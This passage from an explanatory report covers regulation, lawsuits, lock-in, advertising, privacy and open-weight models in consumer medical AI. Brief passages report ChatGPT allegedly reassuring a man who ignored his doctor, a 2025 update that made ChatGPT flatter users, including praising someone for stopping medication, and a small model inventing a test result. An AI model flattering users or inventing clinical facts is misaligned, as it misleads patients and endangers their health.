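Regulators acted against diagnostic apps years before ChatGPT, mostly over advertising. In 2015 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, brought cases against the sellers of MelApp and Mole Detective, which claimed to assess the risk of melanoma from a photograph of a mole. In 2016 it acted against the maker of Instant Blood Pressure, which used a phone's camera and microphone to estimate blood pressure. Researchers had found that the app gave about three-quarters of people with high blood pressure a reading in the normal range. Each company had claimed an accuracy it couldn't support, so the FTC had a specific statement to disprove.

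In Britain, Babylon Health offered a triage chatbot that it had registered as a medical device in the lowest risk class. Over several years, David Watkins, a hospital consultant, published examples in which the chatbot appeared to miss signs of serious illness. The regulator, the MHRA, told him in 2020 that it shared his concerns, but the chatbot stayed available. Babylon collapsed in 2023 for financial reasons.

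Most current cases are against OpenAI. Leila Turner-Scott sued in May 2026 over the death of her son Sam Nelson, a student who had asked ChatGPT about drug doses and combinations. In October David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington State, alleged that ChatGPT had helped him choose medications and doses and reassured him when he ignored his doctor, before he went into hospital with mental health problems (CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026)). A California court is handling Winters' case together with many others about ChatGPT, so its early rulings may affect them all.

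States are suing as well. On 14 October, eight attorneys general, from Arizona to West Virginia, filed separate but coordinated complaints against OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Florida had sued in June, and Texas followed in October (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of falsely claiming that its products were safe and "trustworthy and reliable". Dangerous medical advice is one of several examples, along with encouragement of suicide and poor tax advice. Like the FTC's old cases, these depend on what the company told the public, so OpenAI's general assurances may cost it more than anything ChatGPT told one patient.

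None of these suits seems to have produced a verdict on medical advice by early December 2026, and some may never do so. Character.AI and Google reportedly settled with five families in January. A settlement compensates the people involved but doesn't establish what the law requires.

### Can outsiders check the tools?

Winters still has to show how GPT-4o behaved, and OpenAI decides which models remain available. In the Nelson case, OpenAI told Bloomberg Law that the conversations took place on an earlier version that is "no longer available" (*OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*). Its removal may be good for current users, but outside experts who read the transcript can't put the same questions to the same product to see whether the answer was a fluke. Destroying GPT-4o, as Winters has asked OpenAI to do, would remove the evidence for good, though a court could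 order OpenAI to preserve it until the cases end.

Researchers have similar trouble. OpenAI has redesigned ChatGPT Health since the Mount Sinai team tested it. The company did not offer it in Australia, where Fraile Navarro and colleagues were working, so they had to send their questions to the underlying models without hidden instructions. The consumer product may add instructions, connected records and safety filters, any of which could change the answer. Results also vary with the format of the question, so a company that disputes an outside test can often point to another reasonable format that gives a better score.

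Medical research follows much stricter rules than product releases. Before Brodeur and colleagues let 100 patients talk to Google's AMIE, an ethics committee approved the plan, the team registered it publicly, and each patient gave written consent. Doctors watching the chats had four defined reasons to stop one, including any potential for clinical harm, and spoke to the patient afterwards to correct mistakes. A company can change a chatbot used by hundreds of millions of people without any of these steps if it is releasing a product rather than conducting a study.

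Device makers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused. Companies whose chatbots aren't regulated as devices have no equivalent duty to the FDA, which is one reason nobody has a count of the harm chatbots do.

### Would strict rules keep help from people who need it?

One argument against strict rules is that they could harm people who have no doctor. Approval takes time and money, so a company might switch off health advice instead, leaving these people with a search engine. Maureen Ohlhausen, then an FTC commissioner, made a similar argument in her dissent from the mole-app cases, warning that demanding too much evidence could deprive consumers of useful information and discourage new products. Winters' proposed remedies have the same risk. If ChatGPT had to refuse all diagnosis, it might not have told Peggy Dahl to have her cough examined.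 If it had to end a conversation as soon as someone described an emergency, it could cut that person off before advising them to call an ambulance.

Europe provides limited evidence of the rules' effect. OpenAI left most of it out of the January release of the chatbot version that could read users' medical records. People there still had the ordinary chatbot, so the rules left them asking the same questions of a tool that had less information about them.

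Supporters of stricter rules reply that people without a doctor have nobody to catch a mistake. They also have the least money to cope with an injury, and a right to sue that depends on finding a specialist lawyer in San Francisco is little use to most of them. Stricter regulation doesn't have to mean a ban. Over-the-counter medicines stay on sale with tested labels and a system for reporting harm, and a duty to report injuries or give researchers access would likewise leave the chatbot running.

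Liability could do the same by making the owner pay for harm without deciding in advance what the chatbot may discuss. Whether a free service could afford this depends on how common the harm is. If 100 people a year each won $1 million, the total would be $100 million, or about 33 cents a year for each of the 300 million people who ask ChatGPT health questions every week. If 10,000 people won, it would be about $33 each, and OpenAI might well restrict health answers or start charging for them. Nobody has the figures to tell which case is closer to reality, and OpenAI, which is best placed to collect them, has no duty to do so.

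## How do the owners profit, and can users leave?

If a company restricted its health answers or started charging for them, its users would have to accept the change or switch to another service. Switching is easy for someone who has typed a few questions into a chatbot, but harder for someone whose records, watch and habits all depend on one company. Economists call this difficulty lock-in. It matters most when there is also commercial capture, meaning that the owner's interest in revenue shapes a service meant for patients, because people who can't easily leave have little power to object.

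### Care as an information problem

*The Un-Mattering of People* (Montori, Montori and Montori, 2025) makes the dependence argument at length. Lead author Victor Montori is a physician at the Mayo Clinic, and Harvard's Carr-Ryan Center for Human Rights published the paper.

Montori and colleagues begin their account before AI, when hospitals under pressure to treat more patients for less money shortened appointments and demanded more paperwork. By one estimate they cite, a primary-care clinician would need 27 hours a day to follow every guideline. Electronic records then turned each visit into data, and technology executives began to describe medicine as an information problem. In 2018 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, called medicine a science of information. Montori and colleagues think this description served the industry's interests: "if care is about data then data giants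 must own care".

Meanwhile, hospitals moved their records to servers rented from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and needed fewer technical staff. Many then added software that listens to appointments and writes the notes. Each step saved work, but doctors can no longer treat patients properly when the data is unavailable. The paper argues that this makes a few firms an "unavoidable mediator" of medical services, able to take a share of the value indefinitely. The authors expect chatbots to conduct consultations next, and the chatbots' owners to sell the resulting influence over patients to the highest bidder. They draw on Shoshana Zuboff's idea of surveillance capitalism, in which companies collect data on people's behaviour for free, predict what they will do next and sell the predictions.

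Montori and colleagues also object to the premise. They say most people who visit a primary-care doctor don't present a diagnostic puzzle, and better information would do little to narrow the 12-year gap in healthy life expectancy between the most and least affluent. They attribute that gap to housing, food, income and working conditions. In their view, patients need a clinician who notices their situation and works on it with them.

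The first part of this argument, about hospital computing, describes things that have happened, but the last part is a forecast, and the paper doesn't measure how many patients have been harmed. The paper also gives too little weight to the value of information. Alex, the boy with tethered cord syndrome, had seen 17 doctors and still didn't have a name for his condition. Most Americans who ask AI about their health say they want quick information, and some get it.

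Other researchers gave a narrower warning in *Nature* in 2023. According to The Decoder's *Big Tech's race to control generative AI in healthcare raises ethical concerns*, they feared that hospitals rushing to adopt proprietary LLMs would come to depend on systems that are hard to evaluate. The owners could change these systems without notice, or discontinue them if they stopped being viable. OpenAI has since redesigned its consumer health feature and retired older models. A hospital can at least negotiate a contract that requires notice of changes, but a person at home has to accept the company's terms.

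### What it would cost to leave

A consumer tool has several layers, often with different owners, and some are much easier to leave than others.

| Layer | Who controls it | What leaving costs the user |
|---|---|---|
| Model | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others | Almost nothing, but nobody can keep a version that its owner withdraws |
| App | The chatbot company; Apple and Google influence which assistant a phone offers | Habits, saved memories and any paid features |
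| Connection to records | Intermediaries such as b.well and HealthEx, and the hospital's own patient portal | Signing in again at each hospital or clinic |
| Stored health history | The hospital holds the originals; the chatbot company holds conversations, memories and corrections | Re-entering corrections and losing the thread of past conversations |
| Device | Apple, Google and other makers | The price of a new watch, and sometimes a new phone |

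Suppose the woman with the cough has used the free version of ChatGPT for a year, has connected two hospitals and an Apple Watch, and now wants to move to Claude. The hospitals still hold her original records, so she can sign in to both portals again through HealthEx. Her watch data can reach Claude through Apple Health. But Anthropic offered these connections only to paying subscribers when it launched them, so at $20 a month the move would cost her $240 a year.

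If she switched to Claude, she would also have to re-enter some of what she has added, even though she can ask for a copy of her data. When she set up the feature, she marked a medicine as stopped and entered her mother's heart disease. OpenAI says ChatGPT cannot edit a provider's records or write to Apple Health, so these changes exist only in her ChatGPT profile. If she disconnects an account, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, but anything ChatGPT has repeated in a conversation stays there until she deletes that conversation.

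Devices are harder to leave. An Apple Watch needs an iPhone, so someone who switches to Android has to replace the watch too. Device owners also depend on agreements between companies. Android Authority's *ChatGPT Health is rolling out widely* (2026) noted in July that OpenAI's health feature worked with Apple Health but not yet with Google's equivalent. Transferred data may also be incomplete, because some scores that WHOOP and Oura calculate may not transfer to Apple Health.

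Patients have the least choice over the medical records system, which AI companies don't own. One supplier, Epic, holds records for more than 40 per cent of American hospitals and over 260 million patients, according to Montori and colleagues. A patient can't change that supplier without changing hospital.

By this measure, lock-in to the chatbots themselves is weak now, largely because the features that could create it are new. It will probably grow. A chatbot with five years of someone's blood pressure readings and a record of which drugs made her dizzy would be harder to replace than one she started using last month. People who use a chatbot because they can't get a doctor can switch to another chatbot, but they can't easily do without one.

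### Where the money comes from

Subscriptions create the simplest incentive, which is to keep customers satisfied enough to go on paying. This rewards qualities users can judge, such as speed, convenience and a pleasant manner, but rewards accuracy only as far as users notice it. It also gives companies a reason to keep their best models for subscribers. Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing, so the cost of serving them has to be met from another source of income.

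OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026. As of October, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, adults on the Free plan and the cheaper paid plan, Go, may see a labelled ad below a reply. OpenAI chooses the ad based partly on the conversation and the advertiser's bid, and also on past chats and memories if the user allows personalisation. OpenAI says that ads run on separate systems from the model, that advertisers cannot influence answers or read chats, and that it doesn't optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. Free users can turn ads off, but they then get fewer messages and features.

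OpenAI keeps ads away from some health conversations in ChatGPT, but it has changed which ones. Its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* initially said that ads could not appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health", though the company planned to "expand responsibly". In April, according to the marketing agency TechWyse's *OpenAI Opens ChatGPT Ads to Some Health and Finance Advertisers*, OpenAI dropped a blanket exclusion that covered medical advice. By October it ruled out ads near "personal health" but let some health businesses advertise elsewhere in ChatGPT. Someone describing chest pain should therefore see no ads. It is less clear whether someone asking which foods lower cholesterol would see them, since that question may not count as personal.

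Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI the week the test began, wrote in The New York Times that people had told the chatbot their medical fears believing it had no ulterior agenda. She expected the first ads to follow the company's rules but worried that dependence on advertising would give it strong reasons to loosen them later. The April change in where ads appear fits her prediction, but it does not show that the chatbot's answers have changed.

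OpenEvidence is a free chatbot that answers doctors' clinical questions from medical research. eWeek's *‘ChatGPT for Doctors’ Startup OpenEvidence Secures $12B Valuation* reports that more than 40 per cent of American physicians use it. Drug and device makers fund it by buying short video ads matched to what the doctor is searching for, as MedCity News (2026) explains. Sacra's *OpenEvidence*, an investment-research profile, estimates that annualised revenue rose from $7.9 million at the end of 2024 to $150 million at the end of 2025 and $300 million in July 2026, with reported gross margins of 90 per cent.

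Those figures allow a rough estimate of what each question is worth:

- $150 million a year is $12.5 million a month.
- In December 2025 doctors used OpenEvidence for about 18 million consultations.
- $12.5 million ÷ 18 million is about 70 cents a consultation.

In the Kenyan trial, by comparison, running the LLM cost 4 cents per patient. An advertiser can afford 70 cents because one prescription for a new drug may bring in thousands of dollars a year. A question about a condition treated with cheap generic drugs is worth much less to advertisers, so the company earns most from questions where expensive products compete. OpenEvidence has so far served the public only indirectly, but Landi (2026) reports in *HLTH26* that Apple's new usage study relies on its AI.

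Owners can profit when their tools refer users to their other services. Amazon's Health AI can pass a user to One Medical, where people without a membership have paid $29 for a consultation by message and $49 for one by video, and Amazon also runs a pharmacy. Amazon therefore gains when a user decides to seek care, whereas an insurer that offers its members a symptom checker gains when they stay at home. Both can defend their advice as cautious or sensible, and a user who never learns the correct answer cannot tell over-triage from under-triage.

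Device makers earn their money when they sell the watch, so they have less need to sell ads or data. But alerts help sell watches, so makers have a reason to add them, while patients and health services pay for the ECGs and appointments that follow. Makers can still choose to have fewer false alarms, as Apple did with its five-out-of-six rule.

Health conversations are also valuable even if nobody sells them, because a company can learn from them what patients ask, which replies confuse them and where its model fails. Barnhart cites an analysis of more than 500,000 Microsoft Copilot conversations from January 2026, in which nearly one in five involved someone's own symptoms or condition. Barnhart argues that privacy settings let each person decide about her own data but can't correct the imbalance of power between a company and its users as a group. The paper proposes public bodies to support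 people harmed by data use, and a levy on the owners of consumer health AI to fund ordinary health services. The levy would be difficult to calculate, because a company that uses health conversations to improve a general model can't easily say how much of its profit came from them.

### What the companies promise about health data

OpenAI has changed its promise about training on health conversations twice in ten months.

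| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI said |
|---|---|
| January | It does not train its models on conversations in the separate Health space |
| July | It does not train on connected records, or on conversations that use them, whatever the user's settings |
| 19 November | It does not train on the connected records themselves, but may use conversations that refer to them, depending on the user's settings |

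The latest version, in OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), also covers "content derived from" the connected data. Suppose the woman's hospital record lists methotrexate, a drug that suppresses the immune system. OpenAI will not train on the record. But if ChatGPT replies that her fever is more worrying because she takes methotrexate, the company may use that reply, including the protected fact about her medication, to improve its models. She can prevent this by turning off a setting that is on by default in personal accounts.

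OpenAI has also narrowed its promise about advertising. In July it said it would not use connected records, or conversations that drew on them, to target ads. In its November notice, it repeats this only for the synced data. This doesn't show that OpenAI now uses the conversations to target ads, but users no longer have an explicit assurance that it won't. OpenAI still says it doesn't sell personal data, and users can export or delete theirs.

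Other companies made similar commitments when they launched their products. Anthropic said it would not train on health data that users connect to Claude, and it has promised to keep Claude free of ads. Microsoft said it would not use information in Copilot Health to train models. Amazon said that Health AI runs in an environment that complies with health privacy law, but that it trains on patterns stripped of directly identifying details. In 2020, Google promised European regulators not to use Fitbit health data for advertising in Europe for ten years. Google can't withdraw this commitment on its own, which makes it stronger than a privacy notice that the company can rewrite.

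### What health privacy law leaves out

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) of 1996 applies only to healthcare providers, insurers, the clearing houses that process their claims, and contractors working for them, although many Americans assume it protects all medical information. It protects a blood test result held by a hospital, but not a copy that the patient gives to a chatbot. Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights organisation, told Axios that each company sets its own rules for such copies because the United States has no general privacy law.

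OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Health?* states that HIPAA does not apply to its consumer health product. The company sells a separate version to hospitals, with the contracts that HIPAA requires. The same question about a blood test can therefore have different legal protection depending on whether a nurse or the patient types it. Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026) notes that OpenAI adds its own safeguards, such as extra encryption, but the company chose these and can change them.

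Other laws fill part of the gap. Washington State and Nevada have laws on consumer health data, and the FTC can act against companies that break their privacy promises. In 2023 it fined GoodRx, a drug-discount service, $1.5 million for sharing details of users' medicines and conditions with Facebook, Google and others after promising not to. This approach does little when the promises are weak, so a company can avoid the problem by changing its privacy notice before it shares the data.

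Some risks remain even if a company keeps its word. OpenAI reserves the right to disclose personal data when the law requires it or in a business transaction such as a merger. In 2025 it had to preserve chats that users had deleted, for several months, because of an order from the judge hearing The New York Times' copyright case. When the genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt the same year, its buyers mainly wanted its database of around 15 million customers. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, warns in Harvard Law Today's *Does HIPAA protect what you tell ChatGPT?* (2026) that giving medical records to AI can expose people to new risks.

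### Has revenue changed medical advice?

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published evidence that advertising or any other revenue has changed a consumer chatbot's medical answers. OpenAI lets free users switch ads off, so researchers could ask the same health questions from accounts with and without ads and compare the answers. A difference would need explaining, but finding none wouldn't rule out a bias built into the model for everyone.

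Drug-company money has influenced the advice of medical software before. Practice Fusion gave doctors' offices free electronic records and earned money from drug-company advertising, much as OpenEvidence does now. In 2020 it admitted taking kickbacks from an opioid maker, which Reuters identified as Purdue Pharma. For nearly $1 million, it had worked with the company's marketing staff to build an alert that prompted doctors to consider pain treatments, including the long-acting opioids the company sold. Doctors saw the alert from 2016 to 2019 without knowing who had paid for it. Practice Fusion paid $145 million to settle the case.

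Practice Fusion committed a crime, and there is no sign that OpenEvidence or any chatbot company has done anything similar. But the case shows that an advertiser may want to influence the medical advice as well as advertise beside it. Doctors failed to notice this influence for years, and patients would be less likely to notice it.

Advertising can also work without changing the answer. A 2016 *JAMA Internal Medicine* study of nearly 280,000 American physicians found that those who had accepted even one meal from a drug company, usually worth less than $20, prescribed more of the promoted drug. Some doctors may have accepted meals because they already liked the drug, so the study can't prove that the meals caused the difference. But companies presumably wouldn't pay for so many meals if the meals had no effect.

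A related problem, with no advertiser involved, arose at OpenAI in April 2025, when an update made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively. Users posted examples in which it applauded someone for stopping their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and explained that it had given more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A company that depends on users returning has a reason to train its model on what pleases them, and in this case doing so made the advice worse.

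### Babylon Health

Babylon Health set out to make healthcare accessible and affordable to everyone on earth, but it ran out of money. Ali Parsa, a former banker who had run a private hospital group, founded the company in London in 2013. Its app combined a symptom-checking chatbot with video appointments. In 2018 Babylon announced that its software had scored 81 per cent on questions modelled on the exam for new GPs, compared with an average pass mark of 72. Hamish Fraser and colleagues replied in *The Lancet* that the company had not shown that its software would outperform doctors in realistic use.

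In England, Babylon worked through the NHS. From November 2017 Londoners could join GP at Hand, a practice that offered video consultations at short notice, if they gave up their existing GP. The NHS pays practices largely according to how many patients they have, so the money moved with the patient. Most who joined were young adults, and other GPs complained that Babylon was taking the healthy patients whose fees helped pay for the care of sicker ones. Babylon also signed contracts with hospitals in Wolverhampton and Birmingham but gave them up in 2022, about two years into the ten-year Wolverhampton contract.

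Its Rwandan service, Babyl, reached people with far less access to doctors. Users dialled a short code on an ordinary mobile phone, spoke to a nurse or doctor, and received prescription codes by text message. In 2020 the government signed a ten-year agreement to offer the service to everyone aged 12 or over through public health insurance, and more than two million people registered. Clinicians did most of the work, so Babyl is better evidence for telephone medicine than for AI.

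Most of Babylon's revenue came from the United States. Insurers paid it a fixed sum for each member, and Babylon paid for their care. This arrangement rewards a company for keeping people healthy and for keeping them away from expensive treatment. Members cost more than Babylon expected. Its revenue passed $1 billion in 2022, but it lost more than $200 million. Investors had valued the company at $4.2 billion when it listed on the New York stock exchange in 2021, and its shares were almost worthless two years later. A planned rescue failed in August 2023. Babylon's American companies went into bankruptcy, and the parent company collapsed.

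The effect on patients depended on where they lived. American members lost the service abruptly and had to find other doctors. In England, another company, eMed, bought the British business within weeks, so the 100,000 or so patients of GP at Hand kept their practice. If no buyer had appeared, the NHS would still have had to find them GPs. In Rwanda, Babyl closed soon after its parent failed, about seven years before the Rwandan agreement was due to end, and its users went back to visiting health centres in person.

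Babylon collapsed because it spent more than it earned, and even an excellent diagnostic engine would not have saved it. Patients were best protected where a public body had a duty to look after them whatever happened to the company. Unlike ChatGPT, Babylon employed clinicians, and patients went through it to get treatment. Its collapse is therefore a better guide to the risks of a service like Amazon's, which links a chatbot to the company's own doctors, than to those of a chatbot that people can replace the same day.

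### Is competition enough?

The main reply to the dependence argument is that users have a choice. Five large companies already offer health tools, and Barnhart also names Perplexity. Apple is making it easier to change assistants. MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Health With Apple Health Integration* (2026) cites a report that iPhone owners will be able to use Claude or Gemini in place of ChatGPT in Apple's built-in AI features. People can also consult several chatbots at once, as Hugo Campos did, while few could consult several dermatologists that way. If one company raised its prices or filled its answers with ads, its users could leave in minutes.

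This reply is stronger on price and convenience than on safety. Competition improves what customers can compare, and the GPT-3 experiment suggests that they are poor at spotting inaccurate answers. A company might keep its users even if its chatbot missed more emergencies, and might lose them if the chatbot asked ten careful questions before answering. Published tests could help if users read them and they covered the version on sale. Competition also doesn't help much when every company is tempted to do the same thing, such as show ads to people who don't pay. Anthropic's promise to keep Claude free of ads gives users an alternative, but Claude's health connections required a subscription at launch.

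Prices have so far moved in users' favour, and OpenAI now offers a strong model for free. But investors are paying for part of this while companies compete for users, as they did for Babylon, so current prices don't show what the service will cost later. Prices could rise, as they did for insulin in the United States. Three companies supplied nearly all of it, yet the list price of a vial of Eli Lilly's Humalog rose from $21 in 1996 to about $275 in 2019, and its rivals raised their prices in step. Lilly cut the price sharply only in 2023, under heavy political pressure. Chatbots are much easier to swap than insulins, and more companies make them, so the comparison shows only that having several sellers doesn't guarantee a low price.

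Export rights are the most practical protection. American patients can get their hospital records electronically for free, and European law gives people a general right to move their personal data. These rights work well for the original records but less well for what a chatbot company has added. Users can keep an archive of their memories, corrections and conversations, but they can't easily continue with another chatbot because there is no common format for transferring them.

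Defenders of the companies also point out that medicine has always depended on private owners. Patients take patented drugs, wear proprietary implants and have their records stored in Epic's software, and few people think they should refuse treatment because of this. But such dependence can harm patients. Around 2020 Second Sight, an American company, stopped supporting the retinal implants it had sold to more than 350 blind people. When some of the implants later failed, nobody else could repair them, and their users lost the sight the devices had given them.

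Drugs are a better model than implants because the law limits the owner's control. A regulator approves a particular molecule, and the maker can't replace it overnight with a different one under the same name. Drug patents also expire, usually after 20 years. When Pfizer's main American patent on Lipitor, a cholesterol drug, expired in 2011, other companies could make the drug, and patients no longer depended on Pfizer for it. No similar rule requires an AI company to keep a medical chatbot unchanged or to let anyone else run a model it has retired.

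## Would open models or public ownership reduce the dependence?

Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can keep running it even if its maker raises prices, withdraws it or goes bankrupt. This gives users, from the day of release, a freedom similar to the one patients get when a drug's patent expires.

Some critics of the technology companies therefore argue that ownership and governance decide whether medical AI spreads expertise or deepens dependence, since the same software could do either. A *Nature* article summarised by The Decoder calls for hospitals, academics, doctors, patients and technology companies to build open medical models together. They would train a base model on public data, which each member could then refine on its own patients' records, sharing what it learned. Ahmed and Othman also think that open models could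 be fairer to poorer countries if someone is accountable for them. A government could also run the service itself, as England's does with NHS 111 online, whether or not the underlying model is open.

### What a downloaded model changes

A clinic that rents a proprietary model over the internet sends patients' details to the owner's servers, and the owner can change the price or the model. The clinic can avoid both problems by running an open-weight model on its own computers. It can then also test one version thoroughly and keep using it.

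A newer model can perform worse than its predecessor. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) scores models on the mental health conversations in OpenAI's HealthBench. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 0.627 out of 1, just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 0.620. Their successors, Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, scored 0.568 and 0.591. A clinic that had downloaded K2.6 could keep using it after K3's release.

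The clinic then has to pay for the computers. Lv, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare*, estimate what hospitals in China would spend on running models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights. A small version with 7 billion parameters would cost 50,000 to 100,000 yuan a year (about $7,000 to $14,000). The full version, with 671 billion, would cost at least 2 million yuan (roughly $280,000). That figure may be too low, because it assumes 160 gigabytes of memory on the graphics chips, while 671 billion parameters stored at half a byte each take up about 335 gigabytes.

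Many clinics could not afford the hardware to run a large open model themselves. *BIT.UA-AAUBS at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) describes a research team's entry in a contest on answering questions from health records. The largest open models did almost as well as proprietary ones but often needed more than 140 gigabytes of graphics memory, so the team used them over the internet. A clinic that did the same would again be sending its data away, but it would have more choice of supplier than a proprietary model's customer, because several companies can host the same open model.

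Downloading the weights also doesn't reveal what the model learned from. Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (*MeditronFO*, 2026) point out that a small amount of false information planted in the training data can corrupt a medical model, and that nobody can audit a model fully without seeing that data, which makers of open-weight models usually keep private. The team, based at the Swiss university EPFL, published its data and code as well as its weights. A clinician who checked 60 items from an early version of the data rejected ten, and the team changed its process to prevent those errors. Because the data is public, outside doctors can repeat that check.

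Models this open are currently somewhat less accurate. The team's best fully open model, which builds on a model called Apertus trained by Swiss public institutions, averaged 54.6 per cent on five medical benchmarks. MedGemma, Google's open-weight medical model, averaged 63.8 per cent. Medical training had closed 40 per cent of the original gap between the two models.

Even these independent projects rely on large companies. MeditronFO's training answers came from OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. The South Korean internet company NAVER built its medical model, KMed-31B, by further training Google's Gemma 4, partly on answers from Kimi K3. A clinic can keep using its current model indefinitely, but it depends on companies like these for a better one.

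### How far behind are the open models?

The gap between open and proprietary models depends on the test. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine*, published in January 2026, compared 12 proprietary and 44 open-weight models on medical questions in many languages. The best proprietary model answered 77.3 per cent correctly and the best open one, gpt-oss-120b, 74.7 per cent. But only three of the 44 open models passed 70 per cent, so a clinic that chose one carelessly could do much worse.

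In November, NAVER compared newer models in its *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026). The table shows the best score in each group. All the models shown reason before answering, except MedGemma.

| Test | Proprietary | General open-weight | KMed-31B | MedGemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US licensing-exam questions | 96.5 | 95.2 | 94.4 | 87.7 |
| Israeli specialist-exam questions | 85.1 | 81.6 | 79.8 | 57.7 |
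| Published clinical cases | 88.9 | 83.0 | 77.9 | 63.3 |
| HealthBench Professional (clinicians' requests) | 69.2 | 52.9 | 59.2 | 40.6 |
| HealthBench Hard (difficult health conversations) | 42.3 | 35.6 | 51.5 | 21.8 |

The best general open models trail proprietary models by 1 point on licensing questions, 6 on clinical cases and 16 on requests from clinicians. Developers of both kinds have released newer models than those in the table. The open models that scored highest on the three sets of exam and case questions are too big for most clinics to run. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 753 billion parameters.

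KMed-31B is small enough for a hospital to run itself, and it beat every proprietary model on HealthBench Hard. That result needs some caution because NAVER trained the model to satisfy marking guides much like the ones HealthBench uses. NAVER also reports scores without adjusting for length, although longer answers tend to meet more criteria. This adjustment halved the HealthBench gain of Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues' best fully open model over its starting point, from 10 points to 5.

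For some tasks a cheaper open model may be good enough. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested nine models on cancer treatment decisions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.372 and the open model GLM-5.1 scored 0.325, both low scores. Running the whole test cost $20.68 with Claude and $3.73 with GLM.

MedGemma's low scores partly reflect its age, since it came out in 2025. *MedPsy* (2026) describes two much smaller open medical models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, that beat it on HealthBench and can run on small devices. Google has also updated MedGemma. In the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), a version with 4 billion parameters scored 85 on a task using laboratory test reports, against 90 for the proprietary Gemini 3 Pro.

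Specialised medical training doesn't guarantee an advantage. *LiveMedBench* (2026), designed to avoid questions that models might have seen in training, tested 38 models and found that general models consistently outscored medical ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored highest, at 39.2 per cent, while Baichuan M3, a Chinese open medical model, scored 25.6 per cent.

### Small open models on triage

Exam scores don't show whether a model would tell a sick person to go to hospital. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, Marimuthu, Shraga and colleagues (2026) tested four open models on 78 vignettes from the Mount Sinai study of ChatGPT Health and compared their answers with those ChatGPT Health gave in that study. The models have 7 to 9 billion parameters and can run on an ordinary computer with a good graphics card.

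| Model | Right level of care | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | 84.6% | 5.1% | 10.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 79.5% | 12.8% | 7.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.1% | 11.5% | 15.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 59.0% | 33.3% | 7.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 50.0% | 43.6% | 6.4% |

Gemma 2 got 62 of the 78 cases right and ChatGPT Health 66, a difference that could easily be chance. But Gemma 2 under-triaged ten cases, against four for ChatGPT Health. The weakest models were dangerous: of the 12 cases that doctors had labelled as emergencies and nothing else, DeepSeek-R1 7B under-triaged eight and Mistral seven. The answer key accepted two levels of care for 34 cases, which makes every model look more accurate.

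ChatGPT Health came out worst on a different measure. A fifth model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified 69 per cent of its explanations as containing clinical details that the patient had not mentioned. Llama's count included reasonable inferences as well as inventions, and the researchers admit that its judgements aren't fully reliable, so the true rate of invention is probably lower. In one of the clear inventions, Mistral told a man with no reported abnormal results that a blood-clotting test was raised.

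The wording of the instructions changed the results greatly. When the instructions limited explanations to two or three sentences, Mistral's accuracy rose from 59 to 74 per cent and DeepSeek's fell from 50 to 30. A company that sells a chatbot can tune the instructions once for all its users, while each clinic that downloads an open model has to do its own tuning or trust someone else's.

All four models are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones of similar size would probably do better. Half of the vignettes gave only the patient's symptoms, and every system except Mistral chose the right level of care less often on those than on the versions with test results and examination findings. Clinicians wrote even the shorter versions, so the figures are weak evidence of how the systems would perform when patients leave symptoms out.

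### DeepSeek in Chinese hospitals

China offers the largest example of hospitals running open models themselves. DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. For *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched the websites and WeChat accounts of the country's 100 top-ranked hospitals. They found that 48 had announced 58 DeepSeek systems by June. The first appeared on 10 February, and 37 were in place within a month. Hospitals said they would use 35 of the systems to help with diagnosis and 28 to arrange appointments.

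At least 37 of the systems ran on private installations. Lv and colleagues, who looked at a smaller set of hospitals, explain that government policy encourages this and that it is difficult to remove patients' identities from records before sending them elsewhere. Five of the six top hospitals that named their version ran the full model, but only two of ten hospitals sampled from other levels did. Most of the others used cut-down versions with 32 or 70 billion parameters. Open weights removed DeepSeek's control over the price but left the difference in access between rich and poor hospitals.

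There is little evidence of how well the systems work. Hospitals said they had assessed 21 of the 58 before use and published results for 13, but never explained how they had done the tests. Jiang and colleagues also found 27 studies of DeepSeek in medicine, none of which evaluated a system that a hospital had installed. Half of the studies tested 21 cases or fewer.

In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), seven junior doctors diagnosed a set of cases without help, then again with DeepSeek's suggestions. Senior specialists, who did not know which reports had used AI, scored the AI-assisted diagnoses higher. Some of the gain may come from seeing the cases a second time. The specialists scored only written reports, so the results don't show whether patients' health would improve.

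*Medical AI deepens roots across hospitals* (2026), an article in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, reports that more hospitals are now developing their own models.

### Flowcharts that a doctor can check

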